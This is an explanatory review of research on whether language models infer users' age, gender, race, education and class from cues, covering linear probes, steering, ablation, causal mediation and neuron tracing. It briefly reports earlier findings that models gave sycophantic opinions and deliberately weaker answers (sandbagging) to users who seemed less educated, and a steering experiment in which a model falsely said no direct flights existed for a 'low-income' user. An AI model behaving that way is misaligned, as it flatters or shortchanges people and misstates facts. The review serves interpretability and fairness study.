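# Do language models infer users' demographics from conversation, and could those inferences be used to control people?

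## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Over the past few years, researchers have asked whether a model also holds an estimate of the user's age, gender, race, education or wealth while it produces an answer. Traits like these are called *demographic attributes*. A model's *user model* is the information inside it about the user, whether or not that information is correct. If user models exist and affect answers, two people could get different advice without knowing why, and whoever runs the system might be able to change the estimate on purpose.

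Suppose a user writes, "I'm a teaching assistant and I've just got back into crochet. I've saved £3,000. What should I do with it?" The user gives no age, gender or salary, but many human readers would still picture a woman on a modest wage. A model might infer nothing beyond the words themselves. It might estimate that the user is female and not well off, without this affecting its reply. Or the estimate might change the reply, for example by steering the user toward a savings account and away from shares. All three cases could produce the same sensible paragraph about emergency funds, so the reply alone may not show which occurred. Asking the chatbot doesn't settle the matter either. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a model outputs about itself does not always match its internals.

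The job and the hobby in this message are *cues*, which correlate with a demographic attribute without stating it. "I am a woman of 58" would be *explicit disclosure*. *Implicit personalisation* occurs when cues alone change a model's answer. Almost anything can serve as a cue. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses names and occupations. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) includes a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games as examples.

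### Tokens, layers, activations and directions

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*, often a few dozen. Each layer does arithmetic on every list, mixing in numbers from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reply of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds.

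The lists are the model's *activations*. Each one has several thousand entries in a moderately sized model, and a single entry may not mean anything to a human reader. Researchers often look at the activation at the last token of the conversation because, as Yan and colleagues note, it combines information from every earlier turn.

A list of numbers is also a point in space. Suppose the points from older users' conversations lie, on the whole, to one side of the points from younger users' conversations. An arrow from the younger group toward the older one is then a *direction* for age. To find how far a given conversation lies along it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

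score = **a** · **v** = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here **a** is the activation and **v** is the direction, scaled to length one. If each had only two entries, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give a score of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A *linear probe* is a classifier that learns such a direction, and a cut-off, from labelled examples. It might return "older" for any score above 1.

The same arithmetic can be used to change the activation. *Steering* means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is generating. Subtracting four times **v** from the example gives (0.6, −2.2), whose score is −1.4, so the probe now returns "younger". *Ablation* removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. In the example, **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v** = (1.44, −1.08), whose score is zero. Both operations leave the user's words and the part of the activation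 at right angles to **v** unchanged.

### Why predicting text could reward a guess about the author

Developers train a language model on enormous collections of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Nobody has to label the authors, because each word in a text already comes with its preceding context (*Language Models*, 2023). But knowing something about the author would help the model predict the next word. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else a person with that belief would believe, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

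Probability theory puts the same point in one line:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | author, text) × P(author | text)

The sum runs over the kinds of author who might have written the text. The last factor is an estimate of who is writing.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes the statements in set A, another believes those in set B, and the third believes both sets. Each article has one author and ten statements. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without indicating who wrote them, then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal state at the fifth token of new articles. The classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy, which is about the highest accuracy possible. If A and B do not overlap, an author who believes both sets will by chance open with five statements from only one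 set about one time in sixteen, so even the best possible classifier would get about 2% of articles wrong.

He then set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, and 89% of its output was A-type. So he could both read the state and use it to control the text.

Andreas describes a similar result with real prose. In a 2017 experiment, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network still indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the generated reviews positive or negative.

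This carries over partly to a chatbot and the age of its user. In the encyclopedia, the author's type was nearly the only thing to learn, and the whole point of a review is to express the reviewer's attitude, but a user's age has a much looser influence on wording. The equation also describes a good prediction, not how a network arrives at it. A network with enough word associations could make many of the same predictions without containing a separate estimate of the author. And because a chatbot writes the reply, not the user's next message, an estimate of the user improves predictions in training only where human writers fit their answers to the person asking. They often do, but the argument has to assume this as well.

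### Early history, 2022 and 2023

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) found that models from the AI company Anthropic adapted their answers to the user described in the prompt. In a 2024 public lecture, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg summarise two of the patterns. One was *sycophancy*, in which the models expressed opinions that the user's biography or demographics suggested the user would welcome. The other was *sandbagging*, in which the models gave weaker answers when the user's characteristics suggested little education. These findings concern the behaviour of systems now several generations old. They showed that a description of the user could change the output, but did not establish how.

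In *The System Model and the User Model* (May 2023), Harvard computer scientists Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg used the term "user model" for a system's internal representation of the person using it. They described a ChatGPT dialogue in Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms, even when the user asked for help choosing clothes for a formal event, but switched to feminine forms after she mentioned that she might wear a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the system held a "gender" feature for the user and that the mention of a dress had changed it. They suspected that the feature also existed in English, where grammar seldom reveals it.

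They therefore proposed that chatbots have a dashboard, much as cars have fuel gauges. It would show the chatbot's current model of the user, alongside a "system model" of the chatbot's own state. For example, a 53-year-old user in London would want to know if she was getting advice suited to a teenager in Cleveland.

Viégas and Wattenberg called the argument "tentative and untested" and acknowledged that they had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. They also conceded an objection to the dress example, that the statistics of the training text would produce the same switch in any language model that takes in enough context, even one that is only a giant table of word sequences. They wrote more confidently in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), citing their own laboratory's 2024 probes of user attributes as a sign that the plan was feasible. They had earlier "speculated"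 that ChatGPT has a model of gender in every language, and now wrote that it "appears to" have one.

### Three claims in one

"The model knows who you are and acts on it" packs together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the attribute is *readable*, meaning that a researcher can recover it from the activations. The usual evidence is a linear probe that predicts the attribute for conversations outside its training set. High accuracy is limited evidence of a user model, because the model computes its activations from the text. The activations cannot contain more about the user than the text does, and if the text reveals the attribute, they very likely will too. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that probes can do well even on networks with random, untrained weights. Probes should therefore be compared with a classifier that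 sees only the wording. On the scripted conversations used for the 2024 Harvard probes, Garg found that such a classifier reached 92–98% accuracy and nearly matched the probes, so the probes' scores neither establish a user model nor rule one out.

A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the attribute when it answers. An attribute can be readable from the activations without being used. The activations for the crochet message probably also reveal how many words it contains and whether it ends in a question mark, and a probe could find both, yet no one would expect the savings advice to depend on either. Yan and colleagues likewise object that earlier probing work shows that attribute information can be decoded but not that it shapes the answer. Evidence of use has to show that a cue in the input changes the internal estimate, and that this change in turn changes the reply. A difference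 between the replies to two users is not enough, because the words of their messages also differ and could have caused it directly. One method is causal mediation analysis, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied in stages in *What Kind of User Are You?* They first measured how user attributes in the input alter the internal representation, then followed the effects of that alteration.

The last claim is that someone with access can *edit* the attribute and so change the answer. The evidence for this comes from steering and ablation. An edit is convincing if it moves the answer in the direction expected from the attribute and leaves unrelated abilities intact, and if a random edit of the same size does not have the same effect. "Someone with access" usually means the *provider*, the company that runs the model and can reach its activations. An *operator*, which builds a product on the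 model, usually controls only text inputs and settings.

Editing an attribute can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't use that attribute in ordinary conversation. For example, a large enough shift along a "low income" direction might produce thriftier advice even if no ordinary conversation ever shifts the model that far. Such an edit could still be used for deliberate manipulation, but it isn't evidence that the model treats users unequally by default. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

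### Cue, topic and attribute

The hardest problem in testing any of this is that a cue to a user's demographics can also be part of what the user is asking about. Suppose a user asks, "What's the cheapest way to spend a week in Lisbon?" The topic is budget travel, and the attribute is low income. The word "cheapest" is a cue for that attribute if people with less money ask such questions more often, but students and well-paid surgeons ask them too. If the reply lists hostels and night buses, the model may have inferred that the user has a low income, or it may just have answered the question.

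Suppose the same user then asks what salary to request in a new job and gets a lower figure than another user did. The model may have estimated that the user has a low income, or the earlier talk of cheap things may lower later numbers for any user. In the second case, poorer users would still get lower figures on average if they bring up budget travel more often, even though the model had not estimated anyone's income. The topic would then be a *topic proxy*. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that in real conversations, topic predicted such advice better than users' demographics did.

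It is hard to guess which words will affect a model's estimate. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test with pairs of messages that differed in a budget or luxury word. Luxury wording such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget wording such as "cheapest" changed it in 1 of 16. The test was small, but going by its results, the Lisbon question might barely change the estimate.

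Careful wording can help show whether a probe tracks the user or only responds to expensive words. In their lecture, Viégas and Wattenberg compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", then repeated the comparison with cheaper makes, down to Kia. A probe that tracks the user should respond differently to the two sentences. They took the results as a sign that the probe was tracking the user. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", an intermediate case, because a father's car is some evidence of his child's wealth, while a stranger's car is almost none.

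That comparison only tests readability. To test the effect on answers, Yan and colleagues built pairs of conversations in which the assistant's turns keep the same topics and the user's turns contain either a cue or a neutral filler. This removes much, but not all, of the confusion between the effect of an inferred trait and the effect of the topic. After a user mentions Kwanzaa, the model's film recommendations may lean toward Black cinema because it has inferred a race for the user, or because Kwanzaa is now one of the conversation's topics.

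## Reading a user's demographics from the model's activations

### How a linear probe works

To test whether a model's activations indicate a user's gender, a researcher needs conversations in which the user's gender is known. She runs each conversation through the model, saves the last token's activation at every layer, and labels it with the user's gender. She then trains a probe to predict gender from the saved activations, without changing the language model.

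For each layer, the probe turns the activation **a** into a probability:

p(male) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on give the direction, and b sets the cut-off. The *logistic function*, σ, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. It turns zero into 0.5, large positive numbers into values near 1, and large negative numbers into values near 0. In the earlier age example, the activation (3, 1) scored 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the cut-off of 1 leaves 1.6, and σ(1.6) = 0.83, so the probe would give an 83% probability that the user is older. Doubling the weights and the cut-off would leave the dividing line in the same place but raise the probability to 96%. Training therefore determines both where the line is and how quickly the probability approaches 0 or 1 on either side of it.

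Training starts from arbitrary weights. The computer compares each predicted probability with the recorded label, adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable, and repeats until the predictions stop improving. With thousands of weights and only a few thousand conversations, a probe can easily fit coincidences in the training data, such as one entry that happened to be high in the men's conversations. Researchers usually discourage this by penalising large weights, which is called L2 regularisation. They also hold back some of the conversations, often a fifth, and measure accuracy on those. They repeat the procedure for every layer and report the accuracy of the best one. If they choose the layer using the same held-back conversations, the reported accuracy will be slightly too high.

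The input to σ is a *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Logits are better than probabilities for comparing cues, as an example from the earlier paired-message test shows. That test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

| Message | Probability of "male" | Logit | Odds of "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 | about 16 to 1 |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.5 | about 250 to 1 |
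| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

In logits, "dad" and "mum" move the probe's estimate by the same amount, 2.75, in opposite directions. "Dad" multiplies the odds of "male" by about 16, and "mum" divides them by about 16. The probability changes much less for "dad" than for "mum" because the estimate started at about 94% "male". That starting point is also why "mum" lowers the probability only to 50%. Another cue as strong as "mum" would bring the logit to −2.75, or a 6% probability of "male".

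The starting point may come from the probe rather than from the model's assumption about strangers. The test used a copy of the 2024 Harvard probes, which were trained to classify gender using conversations written to sound male or female. A neutral question resembles neither kind, but a probe with only two categories still has to classify it as one or the other.

The same test covered 520 pairs of messages, each pair differing in one feature. A single emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Typos lowered the predicted education in 8%, while switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect. When the probes were retrained on three larger models, the edits affected the predictions in much the same pattern, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 (1 would be an identical ranking). This was an informal study of single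 messages, so the percentages are rough, but it suggests that probes respond to style as well as to statements about the user.

### The Harvard experiment

Most later work builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It studied LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open Meta chatbot whose activations anyone can inspect. The researchers could not find real chats labelled with users' demographics, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns. The instructions left the topic open. For a male user, they stated his gender and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

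An activation in this model has 5,120 entries. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each category. One probe, for example, distinguished "child" from every other age. They trained each probe on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the other 20%. To check the conversations, they also asked GPT-4 to guess each attribute from the text.

| Attribute | Categories | Conversations | GPT-4 agrees with the label | Best probe accuracy |
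|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 4,000 | 88% | 98% |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 93% | 94% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | Not reported | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 95% | 97% |

For these probes, Chen and colleagues added the beginning of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", after the user's last message and took the activation at its final word. This prompts the model to make a guess that it might never make in an ordinary chat. They also trained probes for steering on the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. These probes were only slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%, so most of the information can be read without the added text.

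They also noticed that accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, and suggested that the probes were therefore detecting more than the raw text. This is weak evidence, because accuracy should rise with depth for almost any property of a conversation, including its topic. Before the first layer, the list of numbers for the last token represents that token alone, and the layers then gradually add information from the rest of the conversation. In the paired-message test, for instance, the effect of adding an emoji stayed around the emoji in the early layers and reached the last token at around layer 16.

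A more serious problem is that language models wrote the conversations. A model asked to write a chat that "reflects" a woman may well have her ask about skincare or childcare. The probe can then succeed by learning which topics the writing model assigns to women. Testing on held-out conversations won't reveal this, because they come from the same source. LLaMA2-Chat wrote some of the conversations, so the probe may have done well on its activations partly because the conversations contained its own stereotypes.

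The GPT-4 check adds to the suspicion. GPT-4 could not determine a user's education unless the chat stated it outright, which is why the table has no figure there, yet the probe recovered the assigned level 96% of the time. The probe also matched the age labels more often than GPT-4 did. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, and it may have learned subtle signs of education that GPT-4 missed. It may also have learned habits of the writing model that have little to do with how people with different schooling write. Garg's finding that a classifier using only the wording scores nearly as well fits either explanation.

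Chen and colleagues did use GPT-4 to check for one kind of contamination, in which the invented users showed attributes beyond the assigned one, for example if upper-class users were mostly men. They found this in at most 1.3% of conversations. The check doesn't cover conversation topics that correlate with the assigned attribute.

Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on 19 volunteers, who asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes averaged 78% accuracy across age, gender and education. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. But every volunteer had a degree, and all but two were aged 18 to 34. If those two were under 65, anyone who guessed "adult, college-educated, female" for all 19 would have averaged about 86%. The group was too uniform to show whether the probes can tell real people apart. Chen and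 colleagues list the synthetic data and the reliance on a single model as limitations.

The same worry came up when the group took the dashboard to a workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), participants said that some probes capture stereotypes more than they give insight, and one proposal was to use real conversations.

### When stereotypes contradict what the user said

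Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tried to remove stereotypes from their probes' training data. They trained the probes only on opening messages. In some, the user stated an attribute, such as being 16. In others, the user said only that she had some questions, and these openings had their own category, "no information". Accuracy reached 100% by the middle layers, which is to be expected when the message states the attribute.

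The researchers applied these probes to 14,000 longer conversations with three open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. After the opening message, the user asked for advice in six rounds. The user's turns came from templates such as "I am really into …", completed with a food, drink, hobby or character trait. In some conversations, every item was neutral, like bread or water. In others, every item was one people stereotypically associate with a single group, such as beer with men or miso soup with Asian people.

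When users stated an attribute and then talked about neutral topics, the information mostly remained in the model's activations. Probe accuracy stayed above 90% to the end of the conversation for Llama, but for OLMo, accuracy on age had fallen to 67% by then. The probe itself may account for some of that drop, because it was trained only on opening messages and might work less well six rounds later.

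When users didn't state their demographics and kept to neutral topics, the probes for OLMo kept returning "no information", and the probes for Llama mostly did too. This somewhat supports the suspicion that forcing probes to choose between male and female creates at least part of the male default. Even with the extra category, though, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" as these neutral conversations went on, and Gemma's other probes became increasingly erratic.

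After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. Llama's figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Mentioning miso soup, for example, moves a model's activations towards those produced when a user says she is Asian. The probes' training data contained no stereotypes, so the writing habits that compromise the Harvard result can't explain this one.

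Finally, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested conversations in which a user's stated identity conflicted with stereotypes. For example, a user might introduce himself as a man and then mention six stereotypically female interests. The probes were usually more accurate when users stated their identity than when they didn't, but not always. Even in Llama, which had retained stated attributes best, the probes returned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. The results were worse in Gemma. When users said they were non-binary or white, or had stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe returned the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%.

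Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured the models' estimates without a probe, using *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. Likely words have low surprisal. They inserted the sentence "I think the race of this user is" and checked which group had the lowest surprisal as the next word. Stereotypes again shifted the estimates in all three models, and in Gemma they still did so for most groups after the user had stated an identity. When users who had stated no identity asked directly for their race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers, so asking would rarely have revealed the inference.

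The study's design probably contributed to the size of these effects. Few people mention six items in a row that all point to the same group, and the researchers picked the items because earlier work had linked them to stereotypes. The percentages indicate what such concentrated cues can do, not how often these effects occur in ordinary use.

### From statements to names, jobs and hobbies

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also trained probes on stated attributes, but each of their 2,500 training messages gave the user's gender, race and class along with different attributes for somebody else. For example, a user might say that she was poor and her neighbour was rich. A probe that only detected the word "rich" would fail on such messages, so a successful probe had to distinguish the user's attributes from the other person's. They translated a quarter of their material into ten other languages to avoid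 finding a direction that works only in English.

They used Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and two American models, GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen user from one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen user from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer, the average AUC across the three attributes ranged from 0.921 for OLMo to 0.999 for Qwen. The probes also handled messages designed to cause errors, such as one in which a pregnant woman says a poor Black man gave her his seat at a bus stop.

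Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes, without retraining, to messages that contained only cues. In Magistral, the probes almost perfectly matched first names to the gender that most often has them in US census records (AUC 0.989). They also distinguished surnames common among Black Americans from those common among white Americans (AUC 0.984).

For jobs, they wrote 25 messages for each of 50 occupations and compared the average gender reading with the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral, so the order of occupations along the gender direction is close to their order by share of women. The class readings were much less consistent. Their correlation with hourly wages was 0.701 for GPT-OSS, but 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

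They also used an earlier survey in which 398 Americans had placed 59 items, from skateboards to opera, on scales of gender, race and class. For pairs of items that the respondents clearly separated, GPT-OSS put about 80% in the same order as the respondents on gender and race, and 68% on class, where random guessing would give 50%. On class, it agreed with the respondents on 89% of the pairs of vehicles but only 51% of the pairs of clothes, so how well a model can infer a user's class from her tastes may depend on which tastes she mentions.

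OLMo's training text is public, so researchers can look there for the source of these associations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 10 billion tokens of it, extracted about a thousand passages for each job and sport, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing it. The share of women in the passages correlated with OLMo's gender reading at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. Training on skewed text is the obvious explanation, but they acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Nobody has yet retrained the model on text with different proportions to see if the readings change to match.

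Agreement with labour statistics can make the readings seem more accurate than they are. If most nurses are women, reading every nurse as female gives a good correlation across occupations but misclassifies every male nurse. The correlations measure how well a model has learned facts about groups, not how well it has identified the traits of the person in the conversation.

### What the categories leave out

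A probe can only return the categories that its makers gave it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used male or female, Black or white, and rich or poor, so their race probe places a user of Korean or Mexican descent somewhere on a line between Black and white. The Harvard "adult" category covers ages 18 to 64, which includes both a first-year student and someone about to retire. Most of the reference data is American, even for the French and Chinese models.

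The method can determine which gender categories a study includes. Chen and colleagues began with a non-binary category but dropped it, partly because the conversations written for it confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Because "male" and "female" had separate probes, a user could still score low on both, though they had not trained the system to recognise such a user. Neplenbroek and colleagues kept non-binary as a stated identity, but found no stereotyped interests for it in their sources. They could therefore test whether a stereotyped interest such as beer would override "I am non-binary", but not whether a person's interests would lead a model to infer that they are non-binary.

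A probe's high accuracy on coarse categories doesn't show that the model uses those categories. A probe trained to separate rich from poor will find whatever best separates those two sets of messages, even if the model represents wealth on a finer scale, or represents income, education and taste separately.

### A model of the user or a model of the words

The main objection, which Viégas and Wattenberg raised in their 2024 lecture as "A world model or a word model?", is that a probe may detect only the words a user wrote and not anything the model has inferred about her. When a user writes that she owns a Rolls-Royce and the probe returns "upper class", it may be detecting the model's estimate of her wealth or only the brand name.

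Their test changed the car's owner and ran through brands from cheap to expensive. Viégas describes the results in *Lecture Notes*, a transcript of a talk at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. When the owner was the user ("I have"), the user's predicted status rose with the price of the car. It rose less when the owner was "my dad" and did not change when the owner was a friend of George's.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the word model. If only the brand name mattered, the line for George's friend would have risen too. The result for the father is even harder to explain by word association, because it matches what a sensible listener would conclude. But the test covers only one attribute and one very obvious cue, so it doesn't show whether the model tracks ownership the same way for a hobby, a turn of phrase or a recipe.

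In the small paired-message test, the gender probe scored a neutral question 0.94 "male" and a message beginning "My husband and I" 0.97, though most people who write that are women. The word "husband" may have raised the score because it refers to a man, but the difference is small and comes from single phrases, so it could be noise. The person who ran the test also checked whose attributes the probes tracked, and reported that all of them were clearly tied to the user except the mood probe, which responded partly to the conversation's general emotional tone.

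A race probe can be fairly accurate even when no user is involved. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on machine-written statements, many of them hateful, about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people. In three open models, the probes identified the group about 75% of the time. The researchers then looked up the vocabulary most associated with each probe's direction and found a mixture of group names, places, languages and stereotypes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for Latino people was associated with a token for "border". They repeated the exercise on hospital notes in which a patient's language or country of origin hinted at race, and the words associated with white patients included "Russian" and "Moscow".

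So a direction labeled "race" may contain a lot of geographic information. Hu and colleagues studied text about groups, and their directions might differ from those that track a user, but their result is still a reason to interpret the miso soup example cautiously. The user's identity was the only one mentioned in the training messages in *Reading Between the Prompts*. A probe could therefore reach 100% by detecting the idea "Asian" without distinguishing whom it described. Japanese food could then trigger the probe just as well.

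Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's training data deals with this problem, at least for stated attributes, by including examples about rich neighbours. The problem remains for cues, because their messages about jobs and hobbies were all in the first person. They did not compare sentences such as "I work as a nanny" and "my neighbour works as a nanny" for the 50 occupations. Without that comparison, their correlations are consistent with a model of the user, but also with an older finding they cite, that simple word vectors arrange cultural items by gender, race and class, even though these vectors assign one fixed list of numbers to each word and have no user to represent.

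Both accounts may be partly right. In their 2025 article, Viégas and Wattenberg call the idea of interpretable world models controversial and acknowledge that a typical network may combine such models with "inscrutable memorized statistics". A probe would combine the two into a single number. The estimate of the user may account for most of that number after "I have a Rolls-Royce", while memorized associations might account for most of it after six rounds of stereotyped snacks.

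Changing the owner of the car can't show whether the estimate affects the reply, so Viégas and Wattenberg kept the message the same, changed the activations, and compared the replies.

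## Whether the demographic signal changes the answers

The Harvard group made this comparison by steering the model, in the same 2024 study that produced the probes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, while ablation removes the component along it. Suppose three users' conversations score 3, 1 and −2 along a direction for wealth. Adding four times the direction raises the scores to 7, 5 and 2, so all three users look richer, but the gaps between them stay the same. Ablation sets all three scores to 0, so the edited layer no longer distinguishes the users along that direction. Steering therefore tests how the model responds when a researcher shifts the score, while ablation tests how it responds without the score the conversation produced. But a score of 0 isn't always neutral. If conversations without any cue usually score 1, ablation makes every user look slightly poorer than a typical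 user who gave no cue.

### The Harvard steering test

The Harvard researchers shifted the activations in layers 20 to 29 of the 40-layer LLaMA2-Chat-13B along directions given by their probes' weights. For each of the four attributes, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. The model answered each question under opposite settings, such as "male" and "female", and the researchers asked GPT-4 to identify which answer came from which setting. Guessing would be right about half the time.

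They tried this with both the *reading probes*, trained with the added sentence about the user, and the *control probes*, trained without it. Depending on the attribute, steering succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions with the control probes and on 80% to 93% with the reading probes. The reading probes were worse at changing the answers even though they classified users slightly more accurately. They were fitted at the end of the added sentence, which doesn't appear in an ordinary chat, so their directions may not match the ones that matter when a reply begins. With only 30 questions per attribute, some of the gap could also be chance.

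In the most worrying example, about a trip to Hawaii, the model replied that no direct flights existed when the user's socioeconomic status was set to low. A cheaper hotel might be a reasonable suggestion for someone on a small budget, but whether a flight exists doesn't depend on the user's income. The edit changed what the model presented as fact, and a user who saw only that reply would have no reason to suspect it.

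### What successful steering leaves open

These results show that moving the activations along the direction is enough to change the answer, but they don't establish whether the unedited model relies on that direction when it answers a real user. One reason is that the edit may be larger than any shift an ordinary conversation produces.

The direction may also represent the idea of poverty without attaching it to the user. Adding it would then make the model more likely to mention budget airlines and second-hand shops, much as a mention of poverty anywhere in the conversation might. GPT-4 could still sort the answers correctly. The "word model" objection to reading the direction therefore applies to the edit too.

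GPT-4's success rate also measures only whether it can tell two answers apart, not how much they differ. One stereotyped detail in a long reply may be enough for it to identify the setting.

### Following a cue through to the answer

Causal mediation analysis separates the part of a cue's effect that passes through the model's estimate of the user from the part that comes directly from the words. Write M(cue) for the internal estimate that a message with the cue produces, and Y(words, estimate) for the reply given certain words and a certain estimate. Then:

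total effect = Y(cue, M(cue)) − Y(neutral, M(neutral))

indirect effect = Y(neutral, M(cue)) − Y(neutral, M(neutral))

The indirect effect is how much the answer changes when the message stays neutral but the model's internal estimate is replaced with the one the cue would have produced. Suppose the model suggests a £150 hotel after a neutral message and a £90 hotel after a message with a low-income cue, a total effect of −£60. If it suggests a £120 hotel after the neutral message with the replaced estimate, the indirect effect is −£30, so half of the total effect passes through the estimate.

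In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied this approach to several open models, with ChatGPT and LLaMA playing the users. They used linear probes to measure the link from the message to the estimate, and deleted single words from a message to see how far each deletion moved the probe's prediction. To check the results on real people, they took gender probes trained only on scripted conversations and tested them on Reddit comments whose writers had reported their gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 test on 19 volunteers, though if men and women tend to comment on different subjects, topic could account for a good part of the accuracy.

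To measure how a model's estimate of a user's demographics affects its replies, researchers edited the estimate and compared the replies to 120 requests. They report that the edit had the same effect as stating the attribute in the conversation. As they raised the estimate of a user's socioeconomic status step by step, the model suggested more expensive items.

The comparison with stated attributes improves on the 2024 test because it ties the edit's effect to something a user might type. But the edit was still a shift along the probe's direction, not the value M(cue) a hobby or a turn of phrase would have produced. An ordinary cue might move the estimate a tenth as far and leave the reply unchanged. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues say only that the analysis "suggests" a causal role.

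### Tracing an inference through single neurons

Instead of looking for a direction, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for individual neurons that contribute to an inference about the user. A *neuron* here is one of the thousands of simple units inside a layer, each of which outputs a single number. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the next token as

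contribution = (the neuron's value) × (how steeply the output changes with that value)

A neuron with a value of 2 and a slope of 0.5 contributes 1. If the output's total score is 20, the neuron's share is 5%. The shares are estimates because the slopes come from a simplified version of the model in which each step is approximately linear.

Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct prompts in which the user stated a fact about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asked for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. The researchers wrote the start of the box for the model, up to the gender field, so that its next word had to be a gender. They then traced which neurons had contributed to that word.

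One neuron in layer 24, which an automatic system had labelled as responding to gender markers, contributed 5.2% on average in the "male" cases and 1.0% in the others. Its contribution separated the two groups perfectly. For non-binary users, a layer-18 neuron labelled with gender identity and pronouns contributed 10.0%, compared with 1.8% for everyone else.

This is weak evidence about ordinary chats because the prompts force the model to state a gender, which is why Arora and colleagues call the dataset "relatively contrived". Neurons that help fill in a gender field may play no part when the same user asks for a training plan. The researchers also reported only estimates of how much the neurons contributed to the gender answers, whereas for a question about state capitals they changed the neurons' values and saw the answer change.

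Good separation between groups isn't sufficient either. Seven of the 16 neurons listed for non-binary users are active on every task, and the researchers had set them aside elsewhere for that reason. Their contributions still separated non-binary users from the rest almost perfectly.

Arora and colleagues also found that the model does not store its inferences at a fixed token position, so a probe that reads only the last token could miss some of them.

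### Matched conversations about films

Yan and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests on implicit cues. They used GPT-4o to write 50 sets of matched cued and neutral conversations, with five exchanges in each conversation. Each cued conversation signalled one of nine groups (Black, Asian, white, male, female, child, adolescent, adult or older adult), with one cue in every user message. Each conversation ended with the same request for five films and was given to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4.

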